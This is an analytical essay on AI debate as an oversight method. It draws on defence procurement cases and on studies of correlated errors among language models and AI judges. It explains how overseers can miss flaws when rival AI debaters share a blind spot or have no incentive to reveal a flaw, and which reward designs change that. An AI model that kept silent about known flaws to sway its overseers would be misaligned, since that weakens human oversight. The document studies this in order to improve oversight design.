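Part of this effect comes from the fallible model that answered the questions, which a better experiment could replace. The larger judge was right 98% of the time with no checks, so the dishonest debaters cannot have been very convincing. The column for 20 checks also comes from only 39 debates. But the smaller judge's error would remain even if every answer were correct. In cross-examination over a circuit, the rules ensure that the last gate settles the dispute, so a judge who checks it correctly must reach the right verdict. Free-form debate has no such rule, and the judge also has to know which claim is worth checking.

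### The 2008 tanker protest

Written rules can help the judge check what a rival exposes. On February 29, 2008, the US Air Force chose Northrop Grumman over Boeing to supply a new tanker, an aircraft that refuels others in flight. Boeing protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and rules on complaints from losing bidders.

Gordon (2008) told Congress in *Air Force Procurement* that Boeing raised more than 20 main challenges and added to its protest seven times. GAO's lawyers, who handle protests without GAO's audit teams, reviewed a very large set of Air Force documents and questioned 11 Air Force witnesses over five days. In *The Boeing Company* (2008), GAO upheld the protest on seven grounds and rejected many others.

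The Pentagon counted differently. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary of Defense Robert Gates, John Young* (2008), Gates said GAO had upheld eight of slightly more than a hundred issues, and the U.S. Air Force's *Pentagon officials reopen bidding on tanker contract* has similar numbers. Michael Donley, the acting Air Force secretary, noted that some of the hundred overlapped. GAO's summary also lists eight, because it separates two faults in one cost estimate.

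For each ground that it upheld, GAO could set one document or statement beside another:

| Subject | What the rules or the record said | What the Air Force did |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Some requirements matter more than others | Did not apply the stated order of importance |
| Fuel delivered at a distance | No credit for exceeding the stated objective | Gave Northrop Grumman credit for exceeding it |
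| Refuelling every aircraft type | It had twice told Northrop Grumman that its tanker's top speed was too low | Accepted a promised solution without showing that it would work |
| Discussions | It had told Boeing that its bid fully met an objective | Changed its mind without telling Boeing |
| Maintenance | Bidders must commit to a two-year deadline | Treated a refusal to commit as an oversight |
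| Construction costs | Estimates must reflect each bid | Used a hypothetical plan that did not |
| Engineering costs | It had not found Boeing's figure unrealistic | Raised the figure anyway |

Boeing, which had a strong motive and knew the competition in detail, pointed out the faults. GAO knew much less about aircraft, but it could confirm them without knowing how to design a tanker. On refuelling, it found that the Air Force had no adequate analysis showing that Northrop Grumman's aircraft could fly fast enough, and it did not have to calculate this itself. The faults were serious. With the cost errors corrected, Boeing's bid had the lower estimated lifetime cost.

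The case supports the third premise, but for a narrower question than the one the Air Force had to answer. GAO ruled on whether the Air Force had followed its own rules and took no view on which tanker was better. Two of the objections it did not uphold were more relevant to which tanker was better. One concerned fuel consumption. Even a small difference per hour would greatly change the total cost, but the Air Force had done little more than ask whether the bidders' figures were reasonable. The other concerned Northrop Grumman's refuelling boom, the rigid pipe that connects two aircraft in flight. The Air Force had identified a weakness in the boom and rated the risk as low without documenting why. GAO found both matters troubling but did not have enough basis in the record to rule for Boeing, and suggested that the Air Force look at them again.

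Other objections were not legal questions. At the hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Source Selection and Path Forward Regarding the Air Force KC-(X) Program* (2009), Congressman Jim Saxton relayed the view of John Handy, a retired Air Force general, that Northrop Grumman's aircraft was too large to park in sufficient numbers near a war zone. If the Air Force's rules gave parking space too little weight, a protest about whether it had followed those rules could not correct them. The Air Force had set the rules itself, as the buyer, and had listed 808 requirements. A debate judge with a written scoring guide is in the same position. Debaters can show that an answer breaks the guide, but this helps only to the extent that the guide contains the right criteria.

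The Pentagon reopened the competition in July 2008. Boeing won a later contest for 179 aircraft, at about $35 billion, according to *Air Force KC-46A Tanker Aircraft Program* (Gertler, 2011). That contest used new rules, so its result does not show which bid was better in 2008.

### Testing two fighter engines

John Young, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said at the 2008 briefing that he wanted future competitions to rely less on paper proposals and more on prototypes. With a working prototype, the buyer can check performance claims before making the main award. The Air Force had already bought fighter engines this way.

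In the 1970s, Pratt & Whitney's F100 was the only engine for the F-15 and F-16 fighters. It was powerful, but it sometimes stalled in flight and its parts wore out too soon. From 1979 the government paid General Electric to develop an alternative, later named the F110, and a version of it flew in an F-16 at the end of 1980. In February 1984 the Air Force gave General Electric 75% of the next year's order and Pratt & Whitney 25%, and it continued to divide each year's order between them.

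Once a rival could take its sales, Pratt & Whitney offered a more durable F100, and both firms gave warranties. Competition was not the only cause, since the Air Force had been paying for repairs and improvements to the F100 for years. But splitting the orders kept the firms competing after the first award, when a buyer would usually be left with one expert. It also put both engines in service, so the Air Force could compare the firms' promises with how the engines performed.

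The buyer still needed subject knowledge, mostly to design the tests. Much of the F100's wear came from pilots opening and closing the throttle far more often than its designers had assumed, which repeatedly heated and cooled the turbine. An engine could therefore pass a long run at steady power and still wear out early in a squadron. Air Force engineers had to find out how pilots flew and design ground tests that packed years of throttle movements into a few months. An official with no knowledge of turbines could then see from the results which engine lasted longer.

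### Proofs that a computer can check

In 2026 AI systems solved a series of long-standing open problems and wrote many of the proofs in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. A proof that Lean accepts works like the certificate in the generator example, so the judge doesn't need a rival expert to determine whether the proof is correct.

A valid proof may not establish what the county wanted. Suppose the county wants a proof that a bridge will never carry more than it can bear. An AI system writes this as "capacity minus load is at least zero", using Lean's natural numbers to measure both in whole tonnes. These numbers cannot be negative, so Lean defines 5 − 8 as 0. The statement is therefore true of every bridge, including one that is about to collapse, and Lean correctly accepts a one-line proof of it.

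A rival can help here just by pointing out that the statement still holds for a bridge with a capacity of 5 tonnes and a load of 8. The official can confirm this and will recognise that it is not what the county meant. Similarly, while running debates on a set of programming problems called BigCodeBench, Elasky and colleagues noticed from the arguments that some of the tests used as the standard of correctness did not match the written descriptions of the tasks, and they built a corrected set.

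The judge still has to recognise the mismatch. In a research problem, the formal statement may depend on dozens of definitions, and only a specialist may see that one of them is slightly wrong. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a broader version of this problem, the gap between what people ask an AI system for and what they want. Michael argued there that a method for getting truthful answers would not close the gap, partly because debaters need to know a person's values to tell which arguments are relevant. The county official may know more than either debater about what is wanted, since the county decides what the bridge has to carry.

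## When rivals share a blind spot

The county official could see what was wrong with the bridge proof once a rival pointed it out. If neither rival notices a flaw, the official hears nothing about it, and the first of the four premises fails. A *shared blind spot* is a flaw that none of the rivals has noticed. In a shared silence, the rivals know about the flaw but keep quiet. The judge sees the same thing in both cases.

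Suppose both bridge firms calculate flood depth with the usual formula, and it underestimates floods on this river. The steel firm would gain by pointing out the error, since the concrete firm's pier would then look unsafe, but it doesn't notice the error because it trusts the formula too.

### How often both rivals miss a flaw

Let *p* be the probability that each rival misses a flaw, and *r* the correlation between their misses. Both miss it with probability

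*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that both rivals would miss a flaw if their misses were unrelated, and the second is the chance added by the correlation between their misses. If each rival misses 20% of flaws, both miss 4% when their misses are unrelated and 13.6% when the correlation is 0.6.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
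|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 0.31% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 20% | 1% |

If the first rival misses a flaw, the second also misses it with probability *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.2 and a correlation of 0.6, this is 68%, so the second rival catches about a third of what the first missed, instead of the four-fifths it would catch without correlation. Correlation increases the chance of a joint miss by a larger factor when the rivals are good. At 0.6, it makes a joint miss about three times as likely for the rivals in the middle column and about 60 times as likely for those in the right-hand column.

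A judge who is better at weighing arguments would not change any of these figures, because neither firm raises a flaw that both missed. If the official could find half of those flaws unaided, the 13.6% would fall to 6.8%. But that would require an engineer's knowledge of the subject, and even an engineer would not help if they had learned the same formula as the two firms.

### Programs written independently

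Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, they should rarely fail together.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent,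 and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working alone still make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were very similar.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The programmers were students working on a single task, so the size of the effect may be different in professional work.

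AI coding tools have since produced the same pattern on the same task. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had five such tools, running 23 models in total, write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, at least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The shared failures occurred across different tools and languages.

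Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. The programs had to test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many checked the size of the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain the points when they lie nearly in a line. A few other failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle.

When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs with a majority vote, the average number of failures still fell, from 387 per million for a single program to 131 for a group. Debate should need less agreement than a vote, because one rival who sees the flaw may be enough if the judge can follow the objection. When eight of the 27 student programs failed together, the other 19 still had the right answer.

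### The same wrong answers from different models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of AI models' mistakes. It covers the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if their errors were random.

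This measure differs from *r* because it leaves out how often both models are wrong. It also matters to debate because two models that make different mistakes at least disagree, which warns the judge. If the agents choose their own answers and both choose the same wrong one, they have nothing to debate and the judge gets no warning.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether this gets worse as models improve. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the comparison has to remove that. The basic correction is

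*k* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agreed on 91%, *k* would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gave to each option.

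Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. But the tests were multiple-choice, and the researchers left free-text settings such as debate to later work.

They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make the same mistakes as they do, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from a small model of its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the debaters is unlikely to find, without help, what they have missed.

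Two studies from 2026 put a number on the overlap among AI judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, statisticians can treat them as equivalent to

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of an unclear sentence. On the items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges.

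*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two replies. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

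A high correlation between forecasters' errors can be weak evidence of a shared blind spot. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 questions about future events, measuring each error as the forecast minus the outcome. When an unlikely event occurs, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so these errors can correlate even when the forecasts have no flaw that a rival could have exposed.

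### Whether different developers help

If models from different companies made different mistakes, researchers could choose the critic from another company. The evidence is divided. *Hidden Clones*, a comparison of 17 models that answer questions about images, found a clear benefit, but the two studies of AI judges found almost none.

| Study | Error correlation, same family or company | Error correlation, different ones |
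|---|---|---|
| *Hidden Clones* (2026) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Kim and colleagues' results differed between two leaderboards. On the first, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points, while two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more. On the second, sharing a company added nearly 7 points and high accuracy added about 5. Even in *Hidden Clones*, where the developer mattered most, the correlation between families was 0.53, which is still a large overlap.

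Experiments in which models review work come closer to what a critic does. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. The records of the same-model reviews were also so poor that Song had to discard one batch.

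In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which two models propose evidence for or against a claim and a third audits it. On 300 claims, using an auditor from a different model family instead of the same one made the system's verdicts neither more reliable nor more independent of a single judge's.

Models' errors may be less correlated when the models differ in ability than when they come from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of five small open ones. If a leading model is wrong on 8% of items and a small one on 34%, roughly as in their test, both would be wrong on about 3.6%, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. The small model would flag more of the leading model's mistakes than an equally strong rival would, but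 it would also flag many correct answers. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a small model may not be.

### Two copies of one model

Many debate experiments use two copies of the same model, which is the least favourable case. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked each model the same question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. Errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 between copies of the same Qwen3 model, and at 0.66 to 0.71 between copies of the same MiniMax model. If two copies each miss 20% of flaws and their errors correlate at 0.95, both would miss 19.2%, so the second would catch almost nothing that the first missed. At a correlation of 0.68, both would miss 14.9%.

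*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made rough numerical estimates, the correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from two different models. On this task, a different model would be a clearly better rival than a copy, even if it came from the same family, because models from the same family were no more alike than the rest.

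These figures come from copies that were all doing the same job. A critic's job is different from a writer's, and a model told to look for a flaw may find one that it overlooked while writing. In three of the five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic helped the judge even when it was a copy of the model that wrote the answer. Song found that two reviews by one model shared about 52% of the errors that either had found, so random variation alone lets a second copy find errors that the first missed. Running a critic several times could therefore catch slips, but it will not supply a fact that the training data never contained.

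Copies of one model may also be less likely to disagree with each other. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had pairs of models discuss opinion questions and told them to challenge each other. Copies of one model said they leaned towards disagreement in 12% of replies, compared with 44% for models from different families. The questions had no right answers, so the extra disagreement may not have been useful.

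Discussion can even create a shared mistake. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) describes groups of three agents that answered a question, read each other's reasoning and revised their answers. Discussion made it more common for all three to give the same wrong answer. Debaters in a zero-sum debate have less reason to converge. Assigning them opposite answers ensures that one of them looks for the flaw in a wrong answer, but that debater may not know enough to recognise it.

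### The Littoral Combat Ship

Rivals to build the US Navy's Littoral Combat Ship worked to the same requirement with very different designs. The Navy wanted a small warship for coastal waters that could hunt mines, submarines or fast boats, depending on which equipment package it carried. It asked for a top speed of at least 40 knots, a shallow draught and a core crew of about 40.

In 2004 the Navy gave final design contracts to two teams. Lockheed Martin's design, the Freedom class, has a single steel hull. General Dynamics' design, the Independence class, has an aluminium hull with an outrigger on each side, and Austal USA built it in Alabama. The Navy had meant to choose one, but in 2010 Congress let it buy ten of each.

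Some of the problems that followed belonged to one design, and others affected both.

| Problem | Class | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the gear that combines diesel and turbine power | Freedom | The design of that gear |
| Corrosion where aluminium met other metals | Independence | Choice of materials and too little protection |
| Too few sailors for the work | Both | Required crew size |
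| Little spare weight for changes | Both | Required speed, and growth during construction |
| Limited ability to survive damage | Both | Required level of protection |
| Mission equipment years late | Both | Separate Navy programmes |

Competition can expose problems like those with the gear and corrosion, because the other team had avoided them and had a motive to say so. The other problems are harder for a rival to exploit. GAO reported in 2014 that sailors on the Freedom's first long deployment slept about six hours a day, against a Navy standard of eight, even though the Navy had already enlarged the crew. It also found that extra weight had forced the Navy to accept lower performance from the first ship of each class. The Pentagon's testing office did not expect either class to survive intense combat, because their requirements allowed a greater risk of having to abandon ship than those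 for other warships. In 2022, GAO found that the Navy had still not shown that the ships could carry out their missions.

The two designs therefore failed together, much like the programs written to an ambiguous specification. But a shared failure does not show that the builders were unaware of the problem, and their awareness probably varies from one problem to the next.

The builders must have understood what they would give up for speed. As a rough rule, the power a ship needs rises with the cube of its speed, so going from 30 to 40 knots takes about 2.4 times as much power. Both teams installed large gas turbines to provide it, which left less weight for everything else. The Navy also knew about the trade-off and had openly accepted lower protection. The trade-off was therefore not a blind spot, although the Navy may have set its priorities badly.

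The builders had less reason to foresee the trouble with the mission equipment, since the Navy was buying it separately from the ships. The small crew is the best candidate for a shared blind spot, because the Navy had little experience running such a ship with so few people. Even there, an outsider, GAO, warned in 2005 that the Navy's plans left too little time to learn from the first ships before buying more.

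The GAO and Pentagon findings cover the ships' performance and the Navy's decisions, not what either builder privately thought of the requirement in 2004. In 2024 Austal USA agreed to plead guilty to misleading investors about the cost of its Littoral Combat Ships and to obstructing a federal audit. That case concerned one firm's own costs years after the design competition, so it is no evidence that both teams had private doubts about a 40-knot ship with a crew of 40. The Littoral Combat Ship program is good evidence that different designs give little protection against a bad requirement, but only weak evidence that the rivals shared a blind spot.

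## When speaking up would cost every rival

Suppose the county's draft contract lets whoever builds the bridge keep the detailed drawings. Without the drawings, no other firm can repair the bridge cheaply, so the builder can overcharge for repairs for decades. The steel firm and the concrete firm have both noticed this, but neither has told the county official.

This is a *shared silence*, in which the rivals know of a flaw and none of them gains by revealing it. The second of the four premises therefore fails. The two firms don't need an illegal agreement and may never have spoken to each other, because each has its own reason to keep quiet.

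Suppose building the bridge brings a profit of $2 million and the repairs bring another $3 million. A firm that stays silent and has an even chance of winning can expect 0.5 × $5 million, or $2.5 million. If it warns the official, the county will demand the drawings from whoever wins, and the contract will be worth only $2 million. The firm would be worse off even if the official rewarded it with the contract.

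More generally, let *p*₀ be a firm's chance of winning if it keeps quiet and *V*₀ what winning is then worth, and let *p*₁ and *V*₁ be the same quantities after a warning. The firm gains by speaking only if

*p*₁*V*₁ > *p*₀*V*₀.

If a firm warns of a flaw in both bids, its chance of winning may stay the same and the contract may become less valuable.

Competition may return some of the repair profit to the county, because each firm will cut its building price to win the repair work. If the firms bid away all of that profit, a firm loses no money by warning the county, but it still has nothing to gain, because the county would ask both firms for the drawings.

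### Two hotels

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) showed why a competitor may not expose hidden costs, though economists used to argue that it would do so to win customers. In the paper's example, a hotel room costs $100 a night to supply. Guests who don't think about extras when they book end up spending $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, at which the hotel breaks even.

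A second hotel charges $100, includes the extras, and warns everyone about the first hotel's charges. But a guest who hears the warning can still book the $80 room, bring a mobile phone and take a taxi instead of parking a car. If the guest would pay $10 to avoid this inconvenience, the first hotel is still the better deal.

| Guest | Total cost of the $80 room | Total cost of the $100 room |
|---|---|---|
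| Has not thought about the extras | $100 | $100 |
| Knows about the extras | $90, counting the inconvenience | $100 |

The second hotel gains no guests from the warning, and the first now loses $20 on each guest who heard it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The warning helps the guests, but neither hotel has a reason to give it, even if advertising is free.

The hotels don't earn extra profit from their silence, because competition forces them to return the $20 through lower room prices. Informed guests benefit at the expense of the others. So thin profits and fierce competition aren't evidence that rivals have told the customer everything.

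The result depends on how many guests are unaware. If their share is *a*, the average guest spends 20*a* dollars on extras, and competition sets the room price at 100 − 20*a*. For an informed guest, the room price plus $10 of inconvenience comes to 110 − 20*a*, which is less than $100 only if *a* is more than half. With 80% unaware, the room costs $84 and the informed guest's total is $94. With 40% unaware, the room costs $92 and the total is $102. A hotel that openly advertises a $90 room with $10 of extras can then win that guest, so hotels no longer all stay silent about extras.

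In general, the threshold is the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price. If avoiding them cost $18 instead of $10, hotels would stay silent only if more than 90% of guests were unaware. Guests also learn from experience and from consumer magazines, though Gabaix and Laibson expect firms to invent new charges as customers learn to avoid the old ones. They cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. They point out that this doesn't prove firms are hiding anything, since the information may just be hard to find.

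A government agency differs from a crowd of hotel guests in two ways. It is a single buyer, so once warned it can change the terms for every bidder. It may also have no cheap way to avoid the extras, because repairing a complex machine can require data that only the maker has. In the hotel model, the second difference makes rivals more likely to expose the extras, since a warned buyer would pay more for a bid that included the data. The bridge firms keep quiet mainly because a warning would make the contract less valuable to whoever won it.

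### The F-35

In October 2001 the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin over Boeing to build the Joint Strike Fighter, later called the F-35, after a five-year contest that included test flights. According to an announcement carried by DVIDS, a US military news service, the Pentagon's head of acquisition said that both teams had met or exceeded the performance objectives and were technically mature enough for the next phase. *A Strike Fighter for the Future*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that James Roche, the Air Force secretary, said Lockheed Martin offered the best value across several categories, including technical merit. Neither remark shows how much the Pentagon asked the bidders about technical data, the drawings, manuals and other information needed to repair the aircraft.

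The policy on long-term support is clearer. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary and previously the Pentagon's head of acquisition, described it to reporters (Defense Writers Group, *Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall*, 2023). Under an approach called Total System Performance Responsibility, the firm that won a programme "owned the program" for its whole life. *Contractor-reliant F-35 model a legacy of Total System Performance Responsibility* (Host) explains that the Pentagon wanted to give the contractor more freedom to innovate, with less government oversight. Lockheed Martin received control of the F-35 programme, including the intellectual property. *Lessons learned from F-35* (Montalbano, 2024) says the military gave up the ability to support the aircraft with its own staff or to invite other firms to do so.

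Accounts differ on whether officials had considered the consequences. *Who should own the rights to the software in the JSF?* (Hasik, 2016) quotes a trade magazine's report that in 2001 "little thought was given" to who owned the data. *Has the Pentagon Learned from the F-35 Debacle?*, from POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability, calls the decision deliberate and blames a procurement fad. These accounts could both be true, because officials who had decided that the contractor would do the repairs had little reason to ask who owned the repair data. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) similarly says that when the Pentagon favoured contractor support, its programmes required only limited data.

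Kendall told the reporters that the F-35 arrangement was a serious mistake that had created "a perpetual monopoly". He said the subcontractors were just as keen to protect their positions. Lockheed Martin says it provides all the data rights its contracts require, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants $500M to get data to manage F-35 parts*. If so, the problem is that the Pentagon did not ask for enough data rights in those contracts.

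The effects have lasted for decades. GAO recommended in 2014 that the programme develop an intellectual property strategy, and the programme released one in July 2025. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that many projects to let military mechanics do more of the work never started, because the data cost too much or negotiations with suppliers dragged on. Mechanics also needed contractors' help to repair some corrosion. The share of time that US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in 2021 to 44% in 2025. The decline had several other causes, including too few spare parts and late software, so it does not measure the harm from missing data.

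Both finalists stood to gain from the arrangement. If Boeing had won under the same policy, it would have had the same control over support, and a warning would have reduced the value of the contract it was trying to win. Both firms therefore had a clear motive to stay silent, but it is only an inference that either acted on it. Kendall and the others describe what the Pentagon gave away, not what the bidders privately thought in 2001. The Pentagon had also chosen the policy itself, so a bidder who objected would have been disputing a decision more than revealing a fact.

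A rival's warning that data matter might not have been enough anyway, because the official would still have had to decide which rights to buy and how much to pay. According to Hasik, an official who buys data rights early has to guess at future costs and prices, including how cheaply a second supplier could make the same equipment. The official could easily pay for rights that never lower the price, or offer too little and fail to get rights that would have. GAO adds that demanding more data than necessary raises costs and can lead firms to refuse to bid.

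The buyer can change the rivals' incentives by asking about data while they are still competing. If the county scores each bridge firm partly on its price for the drawings, a firm improves its chances by offering them cheaply, and nobody has to volunteer a warning. Kendall described a similar plan for the Air Force's next fighter. The government would own the intellectual property it needed, and a modular design would let it bring in new suppliers later. The official still has to know enough to include the drawings in the competition, which is part of setting the question. The F-35 is therefore better evidence that rivalry depends on the buyer having this kind of expertise than that two firms hid something they knew.

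### The A-12

In the 1980s the US Navy wanted a stealthy attack aircraft, the A-12, to replace its ageing A-6. Two teams worked on designs from 1984, one made up of McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics and the other of Northrop, Grumman and Vought. In January 1988 the Navy gave the development contract to McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics.

According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the contract had a target price of $4.379 billion and a ceiling of $4.777 billion. The government and the contractors would share cost overruns up to the ceiling, and the contractors would pay for anything beyond it. A Pentagon memorandum defended this as a sensible way to divide the risk.

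According to a common account of the competition, the Northrop team refused to offer a fixed price because Northrop was already building the B-2 stealth bomber and knew what such aircraft cost. If so, a rival knew of the flaw in the Navy's plan, and its refusal was a warning that the Navy missed.

The evidence for the refusal is mixed. GAO's *Navy A-12* (1990), written while the programme was still running, records that two contractor teams submitted bids. The Inspector General likewise describes two teams competing for the development contract. National Security Journal, a commentary site, gives a different reason for the result, saying that the Pentagon chose the winners partly to build up a second source of stealth expertise. The Northrop team may have submitted a bid and later declined to make a final offer on the Navy's terms. GAO's brief statement neither rules this out nor supports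 it.

The evidence that Northrop had relevant knowledge is stronger. According to National Security Journal, the winning companies had much less experience of stealth design. *Avenger II Slideshow*, a history of the programme in slides, says General Dynamics missed the first stealth competition because the invitation went to the wrong address. Supporters of the A-12 had promoted it as a "Baby B-2", arguing that the technology already existed and that a fixed price was therefore feasible. Northrop was building the B-2, so it was well placed to judge this argument. But none of these sources quotes a Northrop cost estimate for the A-12, so any account of what Northrop expected the aircraft to cost is an inference.

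Northrop's incentives also differed from those of the bridge firms. If it thought the fixed price unrealistic, it stood to gain by persuading the Navy to drop it, because its team could then compete on better terms. But it may not have been free to speak up, because the B-2 and the A-12 were both secret, which would have limited what it could reveal about one programme in a bid for the other. The Navy could also have dismissed a complaint as self-interested, since any contractor would prefer to carry less risk. The winning team had a reason to stay quiet if it doubted the price, because admitting this could have lost it the contract. It may also have believed its estimate, since a competition on price tends to select the team that has underestimated the cost most.

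Turning down a contract is more convincing than complaining about it because the company gives up the business. Suppose an experienced team would refuse an unrealistic price 80% of the time and a realistic one 30% of the time. If the Navy had begun at even odds, a refusal should have made it 73% confident that the price was unrealistic (80/110). But Northrop already had a huge bomber programme to run. If that would have led it to refuse even a realistic price 60% of the time, the Navy's confidence should have risen only to 57% (80/140). The refusal would have justified asking Northrop for its reasons and making an independent cost estimate, but not abandoning the plan at once. To interpret the refusal, the Navy would have needed to know how busy Northrop was and how much the two teams' experience differed.

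The Navy's later record does not suggest that it would have followed up such a hint. In August 1989 staff of the Pentagon's comptroller warned that overruns and delays were likely, but a major review of aircraft programmes did not take the warning into account. The review's working group had received strong assurances from the A-12's programme manager. In April 1990 the Secretary of Defense told Congress that development would stay within the price ceiling. On May 31 the Navy ordered the first six aircraft for $1.198 billion. The next day, the contractors told the Navy that they would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb, that the first flight would be late and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications.

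A Navy inquiry concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the extent of the problems, but that officials had not used them properly. The Navy cancelled the contract in January 1991. The case shows how a buyer can overlook warnings even from its own staff. It is a weak example of shared silence, because the rival most likely to know about the flaw had something to gain by pointing it out.

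### What each debate format rewards

Researchers who set up an AI debate can choose the rewards, so they have more control over incentives than the Navy or the Pentagon had. Most designs are *constant-sum*, meaning that the two debaters' rewards always add up to the same total. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and the first debater's chance of winning is *p*. An argument that moves this chance to *p*′ changes the first debater's expected reward by *p*′ − *p* and the second's by *p* − *p*′. If the argument changes the odds, one of the two debaters gains by making it.

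The bridge firms all had a reason to stay silent about the drawings, because a warning would have cut the value of the contract from $5 million to $2 million, whichever firm won. Debaters in a constant-sum debate can't share a reason like that, because their payoffs add up to a fixed total, so no revelation can leave both of them worse off.

An argument can leave both debaters' odds of winning unchanged. Suppose one AI debater has to defend a steel bridge and the other a concrete one, and both know that the county needs only two lanes, while both designs have four. A judge who learns this will think less of both designs but may choose between them exactly as before. Neither debater gains by mentioning it, and in a debate with 100 words per turn, doing so would leave less room for an argument that might win.

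Letting the judge reject both answers can make this worse. Suppose a win earns one point and each debater starts with a 50% chance of winning. If one of them reveals the extra lanes, the judge rejects both designs 40% of the time and picks each of them 30% of the time. If a rejection earns neither debater anything, the rewards are no longer constant-sum, and revealing the lanes lowers each debater's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.3. Awarding each debater half a point for a rejection brings the expected reward back to 0.5 (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5), but neither has a reason to speak up. A public buyer that can cancel a competition faces the same difficulty, because no bidder wants to give it a reason to cancel.

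In the 2018 design by Irving and colleagues, the agents choose their own answers. A debater who knows about the traffic could propose a two-lane bridge and criticize its opponent's extra lanes. This works only if the debater knows of an answer without the flaw and the question allows that answer. The builders of the Littoral Combat Ship, for example, could not compete by offering a slower ship and pointing out the cost of high speed, because the Navy required 40 knots.

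The incentive to speak up is stronger when there is one answer and a critic. Suppose the judge has to accept or reject the concrete design, and the critic gets 1 if the judge rejects it and 0 otherwise. If pointing out the extra lanes raises the chance of rejection from 30% to 70%, the critic's expected reward rises by 0.4. The critic has no design of its own, so this gain doesn't depend on whether the steel design has the same flaw.

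| Where the flaw is | Two assigned answers | Two freely chosen answers | One answer and a critic rewarded for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one answer | Opponent gains by exposing it | Opponent gains by exposing it | Critic gains by exposing it |
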